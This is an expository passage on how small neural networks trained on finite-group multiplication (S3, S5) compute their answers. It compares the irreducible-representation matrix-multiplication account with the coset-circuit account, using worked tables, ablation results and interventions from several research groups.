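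For the standard irrep of S3, the two-dimensional one, the character is 2 at e, −1 at the two three-way cycles and 0 at the swaps. The formula becomes

(P f)(x) = ⅓ [2f(x) − f((123)x) − f((132)x)].

Now let f be 1 for permutations that leave object 1 in place and 0 for the others. This is called the indicator of "1 stays in place". Its parts are:

| | e | (123) | (132) | (12) | (13) | (23) | Share |
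|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| trivial part | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| sign part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| standard part | ⅔ | −⅓ | −⅓ | −⅓ | −⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ |

The share of a part is the sum of its squared values divided by the same sum for f. For the standard part this is 4/3 divided by 2, or two thirds. The shares add up to 1 because the irrep subspaces are perpendicular to each other. The sign part is zero because one of the two permutations that leave 1 in place is even and the other is odd.

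A share is hard to interpret without a baseline. An irrep of dimension d has a subspace of d² dimensions, so a list of random numbers has an expected share of d²/|G| in it. For the standard irrep of S3, this baseline is 4/6, the same as the indicator's share, so a share of two thirds is not evidence of structure. Subtracting the mean of f removes the trivial part and raises the standard share to 100%, but the random baseline also rises to 80%.

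S5 gives a much clearer contrast. The expected shares for a random list are 0.8% for the sign irrep, 13% for each four-dimensional irrep, 21% for each five-dimensional one and 30% for the six-dimensional one. A 30% share would therefore be ordinary for the six-dimensional irrep but 36 times the expected share for the sign irrep. With its mean subtracted, the S5 indicator of "1 stays in place" lies entirely in the standard irrep's subspace, so that irrep's share is 100%, compared with about 13% for a random list.

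For measurements on activations, random numbers can be too weak a baseline. Sivasankar scored 200 untrained S5 networks on how much their units agreed on which irrep was strongest. The 95th percentile was 0.40, compared with 0.08 for random noise, so averaging activations by answer seems to create some structure before any training. Activations also need centring, because ReLU outputs usually have a positive mean, which would inflate the trivial irrep's share.

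A reading can also be low even when a network has learned structure. Sivasankar's score leaves out one-dimensional irreps on non-abelian groups. In networks trained on D_16, the symmetries of a 16-sided polygon, those irreps accounted for about half of the squared size of the averaged activations. Averaging by answer can also cancel a unit's activity completely, even if the unit computes a product of two matrix entries.

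*Learning words in groups* (2025) projects the rows of a network's weight matrices onto subspaces belonging to the group, and uses heatmaps to show how the rows divide among them. For ReLU networks trained on S4 and other groups, the heatmaps have a block structure with some noise.

A high share does not determine which function the neuron has learned. The standard irrep of S5, for example, has a 16-dimensional subspace that contains its character, its individual matrix entries and all their linear combinations. To identify the function, Wu and colleagues first check that each of the neuron's three lists lies mostly in one irrep subspace (over 90%, for example). They then fit a matrix A so that the trace of ρ(g)A matches the weight for each g. For the standard irrep, this means fitting 16 numbers to 120 weights. The entries of A identify which linear combination the neuron has learned.

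### Measuring concentration on cosets

Stander and colleagues measure how nearly constant a function is on the cosets of a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = (sum over cosets of the variance of f on that coset) / (variance of f on the whole group)

This coset concentration is 0 if f is constant on every coset. Despite the name, a lower number means more concentration. The subgroup has left and right cosets, so one has to choose which to use.

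The sign function on S3, for example, has variance 1. It is constant on each coset of the even subgroup A3, so C_H = 0. Each of the three cosets of {e, (12)} contains one even and one odd permutation, so the variance on each is 1 and C_H = 3.

The indicator of "1 stays in place" has variance 2/9. It is constant on the cosets of {e, (23)}, so its score there is 0. On each coset of A3 it has the value 1 once and 0 twice, which again gives a variance of 2/9, so its score is 2. The table adds the character of the standard irrep and the average score of a function with random values:

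| Function on S3 | Irrep, after subtracting the mean | C_H for A3 | C_H for {e, (12)} | C_H for {e, (23)} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | all sign | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "1 stays in place" | all standard | 2 | 2.25 | 0 |
| standard character | all standard | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| random values | mixed | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

These scores exceed 1 because the formula adds the variances instead of averaging them. With k cosets, C_H can be anything from 0 to k, and its average for random values is k(|G| − k)/(|G| − 1). In S5 that average is about 2 for the even subgroup (two cosets) and about 30 for a two-element subgroup (60 cosets), so a score of 1 is already a sign of structure. Dividing C_H by k gives the fraction of the variance that lies within cosets, which is easier to compare between subgroups.

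This affects how to read a neuron that Stander and colleagues followed during training on S5. For a 20-element subgroup with six cosets, its score fell from 2.96 at 100,000 steps to below 0.00001 at 130,000. Dividing 2.96 by six gives 0.49, so differences between cosets already accounted for about half of the variance at 100,000 steps, compared with about 4% for random values. This agrees with their plot, where the neuron already had strongly negative values on one of the cosets at that step, though they describe it as not yet concentrated.

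S5 has only 156 subgroups, so a computer can try all of them and keep the one with the lowest score. The search has to leave out {e}, because its cosets are single elements and every function scores 0 on it. A function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of any subgroup of H, so the largest subgroup with a score near 0 is the informative one.

### Functions that fit both descriptions

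The function "1 stays in place" is perfectly concentrated on cosets and, after centring, belongs entirely to the standard irrep. A neuron with these weights would therefore count as evidence for both the coset and the irrep explanations. This overlap occurs because, as Stander and colleagues prove in general, a coset's indicator can contain only the irreps that occur when the group permutes the cosets. The group permutes the three cosets of {e, (23)} as it would three coordinates, which involves only the trivial and standard irreps.

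A function can have either property without the other, as Wu and colleagues point out. The standard character of S5 lies in one irrep subspace but reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than {e}. The indicator of {e, (12)} in S5 is constant on the cosets of that subgroup, but Stander and colleagues calculate that it has parts in five non-trivial irreps, none with more than 31% of the total after centring. A neuron with both properties is therefore a more specific finding than a neuron with only one.

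### From correlation to use

A pattern in the weights may have little effect on the answers. Sivasankar reports that in an earlier run on modular addition, deleting the layer his method measures reduced accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while deleting any other component reduced it by at least 88. The structure in that layer may therefore accompany the main computation without performing most of it. Chen and colleagues likewise describe their evidence for multiplication modulo 165 as only correlational, although character formulas explained between 71% and 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class.

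Ablation tests whether a network uses a component by deleting it and measuring the network's performance again. Chughtai and colleagues delete the part that is essential under their explanation, which should raise the loss, and separately delete everything else, which should not.

A made-up S3 network shows why the choice of performance measure matters. Let the logit for c be the sign of abc⁻¹ plus its standard character:

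| Parts kept | Right answer | Two wrong answers of the same sign | Three wrong answers of the other sign | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.14 |
| standard only | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| sign only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.23 |

Removing the sign part almost triples the loss, so the network does use the sign. Accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the network still gets every product right. When the standard part is removed instead, the right answer ties with two wrong ones.

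Ablation can show that a network's answers depend on a subspace, but several explanations may involve the same subspace. Deleting the standard irrep from an S3 network would remove the irrep's matrix entries, its character and the varying part of the function that indicates whether 1 stays in place. A large drop in performance would therefore fit an explanation based on matrices as well as one based on cosets.

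Stander and colleagues also tested their coset explanation by making changes to the network whose effects it predicts in detail, such as exchanging the left and right embeddings or replacing the ReLU with an absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the coset explanation cannot describe and got results in the same direction. They concluded that such tests can provide strong evidence against an explanation, but weaker evidence for one.

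## Does the network multiply matrices?

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that a network trained on any finite group turns its two inputs into matrices of an irrep, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. They call this algorithm group composition via representations. Their measurements on an S5 network fit the first and last steps closely, but do not show how the network would multiply the matrices.

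### The algorithm

For an irrep ρ with character χ, the steps are:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score χ(abc⁻¹), which is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

A network can do this for several irreps at once and add up the scores.

Steps 1 and 3 are easy for a network. The embeddings can store any numbers for each element, including the entries of its matrix. In step 3, each score is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), with fixed weights that depend only on c. For the S3 matrices given earlier, these weights are the matching entries of ρ(c). As in the clock algorithm, the hard part is the multiplication in step 2. Chughtai and colleagues therefore consider the algorithm natural for networks, although it looks overly complex to people.

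Take (12)(13) = (132) in S3. The standard irrep gives the product the matrix with rows (−½, √3/2) and (−√3/2, −½). For c = (132), the score is ¼ + ¾ + ¾ + ¼ = 2. For c = e, only the diagonal counts, and the score is −½ − ½ = −1. The full set of scores is:

| Candidate c | (132) | (12) | (13) | (23) | e | (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| sign | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
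| both | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

These are the scores of the made-up S3 network in the previous section, where the sign alone left a three-way tie. Adding the sign to the standard irrep lowers the scores of the three swaps, which had been the second highest, so the correct answer's lead grows from 2 to 3.

### Why the right answer scores highest

The proof uses the fact that a character is largest at the identity. In a group of n elements, every element g satisfies gⁿ = e, so ρ(g)ⁿ is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of ρ(g) (a factor by which the matrix scales some vector) therefore satisfies λⁿ = 1, so λ is a complex number of size 1 and its real part is at most 1.

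The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so for a real irrep of dimension d it is at most d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1. A matrix whose nth power is the identity can be made diagonal by a change of coordinates, so if all its eigenvalues are 1, it is the identity matrix.

The score χ(abc⁻¹) thus reaches its maximum exactly when ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which is always true for c = ab. If ρ is faithful, it maps only e to the identity matrix, so ab is the only answer with the top score. If ρ isn't faithful, every c with ρ(c) = ρ(ab) has the same top score, as happened with the sign. When a network adds the scores of several irreps with positive weights, ab has the maximum score in each of them, so it also has the highest total. It is the only answer with that total if e is the only element that all the irreps map to the identity matrix.

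### Measurements on an S5 network

Chughtai and colleagues tested the account in detail on one S5 network. They first compared its logits with the characters of abc⁻¹. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign and zero for every other non-trivial irrep. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations add, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this combination of the two lowered the loss on held-out pairs by 70%, so the remaining variance was not helping the network.

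The correlations imply that the sign character has about two thirds of the standard character's weight, which makes sense because that weight increases the right answer's lead. The standard character alone gives the right answer 4 and gives 2 to each of the ten answers that differ from it by a single swap. Adding the sign character at that weight pushes those ten below the 20 answers that differ from the right one by a three-way cycle, and the lead grows from 2 to 3. Removing the sign character from the logits raised the loss from 2.38×10⁻⁶ to 0.0006, which is still low. Removing the standard character raised it to 7.23, well above the 4.8 that comes from giving every answer equal probability.

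The embeddings are just as selective. The combined weights from each input to the neurons could have rank 120, with 120 independent patterns across the group elements. Their rank is only 17, with 16 dimensions for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign. The standard irrep accounts for 93.0% of the embeddings and the sign for 6.95%, whereas random weights would have about 14% in the two subspaces combined. The output weights are slightly less concentrated, with 5.96% outside the two subspaces. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that 5.96%, the loss rose to 4.80, which is no better than guessing.

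The neurons fall into separate groups, with seven responding to the sign irrep, 119 to the standard irrep and two always off. The next table divides the variance of their outputs into parts that depend on the matrix of a, the matrix of b and the matrix of the product.

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

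Only the ρ(ab) part matters for the answers, as experiments on the neurons' outputs show:

| Change to the neurons' outputs | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.38×10⁻⁶ |
| remove the ρ(a) and ρ(b) directions | unchanged |
| remove the sign ρ(ab) direction | 0.0009 |
| remove the standard ρ(ab) directions | 7.55 |
| replace the outputs with the exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00×10⁻⁷ |

Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices. After a change of coordinates, the neurons' outputs gave the standard matrix of ab with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. They could not do this for the irreps the network had not learned. In matching coordinates, the output weights had the pattern of a trace calculation between two 4 × 4 matrices, as step 3 requires.

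### How ReLU neurons could multiply

Chughtai and colleagues could follow the multiplication of signs neuron by neuron. If s and t are the signs of a and b, a neuron that computes ReLU(s + t) outputs 2 when both permutations are even and 0 otherwise, which equals ½(1 + s + t + st). Apart from the constant, this expression has equal parts of s, t and st, which explains the three shares of 33.3%.

Four such neurons, one for each combination of signs, can isolate the product. Their outputs form the difference |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st if the output weights are positive for the neurons that detect equal signs and negative for the other two. The S5 network has two neurons for each of three combinations and one for the fourth, and its output weights have these signs. Wu and colleagues describe a smaller circuit with only two neurons and a constant, which works because st = 1 − |s − t|.

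Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is much harder. The product has 16 entries, each a sum of four products, so there are 64 products in all. Chughtai and colleagues suggest a formula for numbers that are −1, 0 or 1. It takes four ReLU neurons, two for each term in this shortened form:

xy = ReLU(|x + y| − 1) − ReLU(|x − y| − 1)

But the S5 network is unlikely to use this formula. The formula needs a constant of −1 inside each ReLU, and the hidden layer has no bias term to provide it. The embeddings could provide it instead, but they contain almost nothing outside the sign and standard irreps. The formula also needs four neurons per product, or 256 for all 64 products, and the network has only 119. Chughtai and colleagues expect the network to use a more efficient method, such as Strassen's, which multiplies matrices with fewer products. But Strassen's method still needs 49 products, which would take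 196 neurons at four each, more than the network has.

The network may not need exact products. In S3, for example, suppose we replace each product xy in step 2 with the approximation from modular addition, ½(|x + y| − |x − y|). For (12)(13), this gives a matrix with rows (−0.37, 1) and (−1, −0.37), while the correct rows are (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5). Despite these large errors, the right answer still scores highest in step 3, at 2.10. The three swaps score 0, and the other two candidates score −0.73 and −1.37. The right answer's lead over the next-best candidates is slightly larger than with exact products.

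With squares instead of ReLUs, there is an exact way to divide the work. Let u, v and w be vectors of length 1, and give a neuron these weights:

- left(a) = uᵀρ(a)v
- right(b) = vᵀρ(b)w
- output weight(c) = uᵀρ(c)w

Each of these is a single number. For example, uᵀρ(a)v measures how far ρ(a)v points in the direction of u. Squaring left(a) + right(b) produces the cross term 2uᵀρ(a)vvᵀρ(b)w. With one neuron for each of d perpendicular directions v, the matrices vvᵀ add up to the identity matrix, so the cross terms add up to 2uᵀρ(a)ρ(b)w, which is twice one entry of ρ(ab). Multiplying by the output weights and summing over all perpendicular directions u and w gives twice the character of abc⁻¹. The unwanted squares cancel if each neuron has a partner with the signs of left(a) and the output weight reversed. The standard irrep of S3 needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 neurons, and that of S5 needs 128.

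For an idealised setting, He and colleagues prove that training drives each neuron towards this form. Their theorem describes single neurons, so it does not guarantee that the directions are spread evenly enough for the multiplication to work. They prove perfect accuracy only for commutative groups, and report it from experiments for other groups.

For ReLU networks, the closest thing to a worked-out multiplication step is an analysis of modular addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats the neurons of one frequency as samples from an integral. With w now standing for 2πk/p, as in the clock algorithm, a neuron with phase φ outputs ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), apart from a factor that all these neurons share. Its output weight is cos(wc + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons is close to

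∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the integral runs over a full turn. This is the clock's score, although no neuron or small group of neurons computes a separate product. The neurons only need enough different phases for their sum to approximate the integral. Chughtai and colleagues give no comparable derivation for the 4 × 4 matrices of S5.

### What the matrix evidence establishes

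The recovery of ρ(ab) from the neurons does not show that the network multiplies matrices, because a network could pass this test without multiplying any. For example, a network that has memorised the whole S3 table could give the right answer a logit of 1 and the other five candidates 0. If we add up the six standard matrices with these logits as weights, the result is ρ(ab), because only the right answer's matrix has a nonzero weight. Each logit is a weighted sum of neuron outputs, so we can also calculate ρ(ab) directly from the neurons. Any network whose final layer produces logits like these would pass the test, whatever method it uses to find the answer.

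The recovery worked for only two irreps, which is more informative because the memorising network would contain the matrices of every irrep. The removal experiments show that the S5 network's answers depend on 17 directions that belong to the sign and standard irreps. These findings are strong evidence about which functions the network uses, and the logits are good evidence that its scores resemble characters. But the same results would appear if the network computed ρ(ab) without multiplying ρ(a) and ρ(b).

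The product term's small share of the variance, 11.3%, is compatible with multiplication, because terms in a or b alone can cancel in the output layer. Even the sign neurons, which multiply exactly, have only a third of their variance in the product. The unexplained 12.1% is a more serious problem, because the algorithm does not predict it. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that it is a by-product of multiplying with a single layer of ReLUs, and found that the network's answers are no worse without it. It still needs an explanation, which depends on the step they did not work out. Wu and colleagues likewise object that Chughtai and colleagues could not fully explain the algorithm because they treated the ReLU computations "as a black box".

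In their survey of seven groups, Chughtai and colleagues report that characters explained only 39% to 60% of the logit variance in three of the four S5 networks with this design. They attribute the shortfall to imperfect multiplication, which leaves traces of ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the logits.

A small study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, looked for signs of matrices in another way, using transformers trained on two different 104-element groups with the same character table. It measured how much more of the logit variance the full matrices of abc⁻¹ explain than their traces do. The difference averaged 6.3 percentage points for one group and 3.8 for the other. If the logits were purely characters, the difference would be zero. The author concludes that the study does not show that the networks multiply matrices.

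For S5, the standard irrep's 16-dimensional subspace also has a simpler description. The 25 functions that record whether a permutation sends object i to place j, such as the indicator of "1 stays in place", span this subspace after centring. Embeddings of rank 17 could therefore store where each object goes, together with the sign, rather than matrices for the network to multiply. In their own S5 networks, Stander and colleagues found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication except for the sign.

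## Does the network track cosets instead?

According to Stander and colleagues, an S5 network determines which of many cosets contain the product ab and outputs the one permutation that belongs to all of those cosets. They call a set of neurons that tests for membership in one coset a coset circuit.

They trained 128 networks on S5, using the same design and the same 40% share of the table as Chughtai and colleagues. They also trained 100 networks with twice as many neurons on S6, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects.

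### The sign neuron

The simplest coset circuit uses the even subgroup, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. In one neuron that Stander and colleagues describe, left(a) is −x for even a and x for odd a, while right(b) is x for even b and −x for odd b. Here x is a positive number. There are four cases:

| a | b | ab | left(a) + right(b) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | 0 | 0 |
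| odd | odd | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | odd | 2x | 2x |
| even | odd | odd | −2x | 0 |

The two values cancel whenever the product is even, so a positive output means the product is odd. An output of 0 doesn't rule out an odd product, because the ReLU also turns −2x into 0. A second neuron with all its signs reversed is positive in that case, so together the two neurons detect every odd product.

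### A neuron for "1 goes to 5"

The even subgroup is normal, so the cosets of a and b always determine the coset of ab. The only other normal subgroups of S5 are {e} and S5 itself. According to Stander and colleagues, the networks do the rest of the computation using pairs of conjugate subgroups, which share a coset.

Let H1 be the 24 permutations that leave 1 in place, and H5 the 24 that leave 5 in place. Their shared coset, (15)H1 = H5(15), consists of the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5.

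The product ab sends 1 to 5 if b sends 1 to some object k and a sends k to 5. A neuron can therefore test for this using one fact about each input. The first is where b sends 1, which depends on the left coset of H1 that contains b. The second is which object a sends to 5, which depends on the right coset of H5 that contains a.

For example, give the objects 1 to 5 the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Let left(a) be the value of the object that a sends to 5, and let right(b) be minus the value of the object to which b sends 1. The pre-activations are then:

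| | b sends 1 to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a sends 1 to 5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **a sends 2 to 5** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a sends 3 to 5** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **a sends 4 to 5** | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **a sends 5 to 5** | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Each entry covers 24 × 24 = 576 cells of the multiplication table. The left and right values cancel on the diagonal, where ab sends 1 to 5. Off the diagonal, ab sends 1 to some other object, but the two cosets do not determine which. Any five different values would produce the same pattern of zeros.

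After the ReLU, ten of the 25 entries are positive, and in none of these does ab send 1 to 5. The other 15 are 0, and ab sends 1 to 5 in five of them. An output of 0 from a single neuron of this kind therefore means the product has a one in three chance of being in the coset, although Stander and colleagues describe it as meaning that the product is probably in the coset. A second neuron with the opposite signs is positive in the ten entries below the diagonal, so the pair can detect every product outside the coset. Stander and colleagues found between one and 15 neurons per coset, and typically about four.

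### From 25 facts to one permutation

S5 has 25 cosets of this kind, one for each statement of the form "i goes to j". If the product is (15)(24), which reverses the order of the five objects, the circuits for "1 goes to 5", "2 goes to 4", "3 goes to 3", "4 goes to 2" and "5 goes to 1" output 0, and the other 20 are active. The active circuits for object 3 rule out destinations 1, 2, 4 and 5, leaving only 3. Each permutation has its own pattern of active circuits, because a permutation is determined by where it sends each object.

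When a circuit for "i goes to j" is active, its output weights lower the logits of the permutations that send i to j and raise the others. A single neuron's effect is noisy, but the combined effect of several neurons for the same coset is clearer.

Other subgroups can also do this. A subgroup with k conjugates (counting itself) gives k² shared cosets, and Stander and colleagues point out that these identify every element. For example, one 20-element subgroup of S5 has six conjugates, so it gives 36 yes/no facts about each element. All their networks had a few sign neurons and at least a few neurons for subgroups that leave one object in place, but many used a mixture of subgroups.

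### Evidence from the trained networks

Stander and colleagues searched for the subgroup that best fitted each neuron. They measured the fit with the coset concentration C_H, which is 0 for a function that is constant on every coset. Over 99.2% of the neurons in the S5 and S6 networks scored below 1, and the vast majority of these scored below 10⁻⁶. Random numbers would not score anywhere near that low, so chance cannot explain this result.

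They then deleted the neurons that scored 1 or more. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the deletion removes only about one neuron from an average S5 network if the share of such neurons is similar in both groups.

Lower thresholds make the test harder because they delete more neurons. Deleting every neuron with a score of at least 10⁻⁵ removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks kept perfect accuracy. At a threshold of 10⁻⁷, many networks failed, but the median network lost 42 neurons and still got every product right. The networks therefore depend mainly on neurons that are almost exactly constant on cosets. But these neurons also lie in irrep subspaces, so this result does not show whether the network uses cosets or matrices.

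Coset circuits may occur beyond permutation groups. McCracken, Wei and colleagues report in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication* that neurons concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets in networks trained on the symmetries of polygons. McCracken and colleagues also found approximate cosets in networks trained on modular addition.

### Tests that change the network

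Stander and colleagues also altered the S5 networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the networks use coset circuits. The results are averages over 128 networks:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 1.97×10⁻⁶ |
| swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| reverse the sign of the left side | 0% | 22.39 |
| reverse the sign of the right side | 0% | 22.36 |
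| reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97×10⁻⁶ |
| replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 3.69×10⁻¹³ |
| add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

Swapping the embeddings for a and b tested whether they hold different information. A coset circuit needs right cosets for a and left cosets for b, so the swap should ruin its answers. Accuracy did fall to about chance. But the next layer has separate weights for each side, trained to fit that side's embedding, so a swap would probably cause errors whatever method the network used.

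The sign changes tested whether the left and right values have to cancel. Reversing both signs swaps the positive and negative entries in the grid above but leaves the zeros in place. Each neuron then responds as its partner did, so the answers should stay the same, and they did. Reversing only one side stops the values from cancelling when the product is in the coset. In the example, the entries on the diagonal become 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 (or the same numbers with opposite signs). The circuit then tends to respond most strongly when ab does send 1 to 5, and so lowers the logit of the right answer. This can explain why the networks did worse than guessing, which would get 0.8% of the products right.

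Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value to test whether the ReLU limits each neuron. The example neuron is then positive in all 20 entries outside its coset, instead of ten, so it no longer needs a partner. The loss fell by a factor of about five million. Stander and colleagues consider this a strange property that the matrix account does not predict.

Adding the noise tested whether zero separates products inside the coset from products outside it. Noise with a mean of 1 activates neurons that should be at 0, so they wrongly rule out the coset that contains the product. Noise with a mean of −1 mostly weakens neurons that should be active, and other neurons for the same coset can compensate. As expected, noise with a mean of 1 did more damage.

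These results fit the coset account, but other methods could produce them too, since Wu and colleagues saw effects in the same direction in a network that cannot use exact cosets.

### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues argue that cosets can explain most of the evidence for the matrix account. They accept, for example, that the logits correlate with characters, but attribute this to the network counting the cosets that contain both ab and the candidate answer c.

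Suppose an idealised S5 network has the 25 circuits described above, and each active circuit for "i goes to j" subtracts 1 from the logit of every permutation that sends i to j. A candidate c belongs to five of the 25 cosets, one for each object. Its logit falls by 1 for every object that ab and c send to different places, so it equals the number of objects they send to the same place, minus 5.

The number of objects that ab and c send to the same place is also the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. The standard character χ is one less than this number, so

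logit(c) = χ(abc⁻¹) − 4.

Subtracting 4 from every logit does not change the prediction. The coset network therefore gives the same answers as a network that multiplies the standard matrices, with the same margin between the correct logit and the others.

The same calculation works for (12)(13) = (132) in S3, with nine circuits. The right answer, (132), matches the product on all three objects, each swap matches it on one, and e and (123) match it on none. Subtracting 3 from these counts gives logits of 0, −2 and −3. These are the standard scores from the matrix algorithm, 2, 0 and −1, each reduced by 2.

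Stander and colleagues prove a more general result, which applies when the group's permutation of a subgroup's cosets involves only the trivial irrep and one other. The function that counts coset membership then has parts only in those two irreps, so it can correlate with the character. The proof covers the subgroups that leave one object in place, but not every subgroup the networks use.

Cosets can also explain why Chughtai and colleagues could recover ρ(ab) from the neurons. The 25 yes/no facts about ab, arranged in a 5 × 5 grid, form its permutation matrix, with a 1 for each yes and a 0 for each no. The standard matrix ρ(ab) is this permutation matrix restricted to vectors whose coordinates add up to zero. A network that has computed all 25 facts therefore contains ρ(ab), even if it never multiplied ρ(a) by ρ(b).

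Stander and colleagues looked for the matrices themselves and found no lookup table for any irrep except the sign, in either the embeddings or the output weights. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues had reported such tables for both the sign and the standard irrep. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a stored matrix, because a table of where each permutation sends each object would also put the standard irrep's subspace in the embeddings.

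The strongest evidence that the network tracks cosets is that its neurons take only a few distinct values. The matrix account requires each neuron's weights to be combinations of matrix entries, but most such combinations are not constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than {e}. The account does not explain why training would produce combinations that are constant in this way.

Stander and colleagues also compared the neurons' output weights. The average correlation was 0.81 between neurons for the same coset, but about zero between neurons for different cosets of conjugate subgroups. They infer that the network groups neurons by coset rather than by irrep. The low correlation is weaker evidence than the high one. The standard irrep's 16-dimensional subspace has room for many uncorrelated functions, so neurons that helped to multiply matrices could also have uncorrelated output weights.

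### What the coset account leaves open

Stander and colleagues say they "completely reverse engineer" the networks. Wu and colleagues object that many choices of weights would fit the description, including some that would work badly.

In the "1 goes to 5" neuron, for example, object 1 could have the value 1 and the other four objects the value 0. The neuron would still be constant on the right cosets, and its pre-activation would still be 0 whenever ab sends 1 to 5. But the pre-activation would also be 0 in 12 of the 20 entries where ab sends 1 somewhere else. A network with too many neurons like this could not rule out enough wrong answers, even though every neuron would have perfect coset concentration.

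The account also leaves the output weights largely undetermined, requiring only that they be lower for permutations in the coset than for the others. It omits the constant that the network adds to each answer's logit, although Wu and colleagues found that these constants vary widely between answers. When they trained networks without these constants, the output weights changed to compensate.

Wu and colleagues prove that a coset network gets every product right if it meets some extra conditions:

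- Each neuron's output weight is the same for every permutation outside its coset, and lower for those inside.
- The added constants are zero.
- Whenever the product is outside a coset, at least one of that coset's neurons is active.
- Excluding cosets can narrow the candidates down to any single permutation.

Stander and colleagues did not test how closely their networks meet these conditions. Wu and colleagues found that the networks they studied do not meet them closely.

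The account also does not explain why each neuron uses a single irrep. A function constant on the five left cosets of H1 can be any combination of a constant and a function from the standard irrep's subspace, but the trained neurons have almost no constant part. Weight decay might explain this. Adding 3 to every left value of the example neuron and subtracting 3 from every right value would not change its pre-activations, but it would make the weights larger.

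This does not help with most other subgroups, whose cosets involve several non-trivial irreps. Counting conjugates as one, S5 has 17 subgroups besides {e} and S5 itself. Stander and colleagues calculated that only three of these have an indicator that belongs to a single irrep once its mean is subtracted. The ten-element subgroup whose cosets Power and colleagues saw in their plot is not one of the three, because its indicator has equal parts in both five-dimensional irreps and a smaller part in the sign irrep.

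Even so, the neurons for this subgroup use only one of the two five-dimensional irreps, and which one depends on the training run. Stander and colleagues see this as evidence for their account, because the circuits behave identically whichever irrep they use, while the matrix account would treat them as different. But they acknowledge that they can't explain why the values on the 12 cosets are arranged so that all the other irreps cancel. They suspect that training favours this arrangement because it increases the right answer's margin over the others.

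## Can the two explanations be reconciled and verified?

Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found that the matrix and coset accounts describe two properties of the same neurons. They also worked out a formula for how the neurons combine, which neither account included, and used it to prove accuracy guarantees for about half of the S5 networks they trained. The other half also have both properties, but the formula does not explain how they work.

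### Vectors that the group permutes

The standard irrep of S3 sends most vectors in the plane to six places, one for each group element. A corner of the triangle goes to only three, because every element sends it to a corner. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes, such as these three corners.

The standard irrep of S5 has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. Wu and colleagues also extracted three-dimensional ρ-sets, which are easier to draw, from the weights of networks trained on smaller groups. For S4, the vectors pointed to the corners of a tetrahedron. For A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, they pointed to the corners of an icosahedron.

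The elements that leave a given vector in place form a subgroup, called the vector's stabiliser. The stabiliser of corner 1 in S3 is {e, (23)}. Two elements move corner 1 to the same place exactly when they are in the same left coset of this subgroup.

### One neuron for each pair of vectors

In a ρ-set circuit, each neuron has two vectors from the set, u and v. All the neurons share another vector, p, which need not belong to the set. Apart from scaling, a neuron's weights are:

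- left(a) = uᵀρ(a)p
- right(b) = −pᵀρ(b)v
- output weight(c) = −uᵀρ(c)v

Each pair (u, v) has one neuron, including pairs in which u and v are the same vector. That makes nine neurons for the corners of the triangle and 25 for the five vectors of S5. Trained networks often have several neurons for one pair, scaled so that every pair has the same total strength.

The "1 goes to 5" neuron from the coset account has this form. Its values for the five objects (2, 1, 0, −1 and −2) are the dot products of p with the five vectors. Its u is the vector for object 5, and its v is the vector for object 1. Unlike the coset account, the formula requires that all 25 neurons use the same five values and that u and v also determine the output weights.

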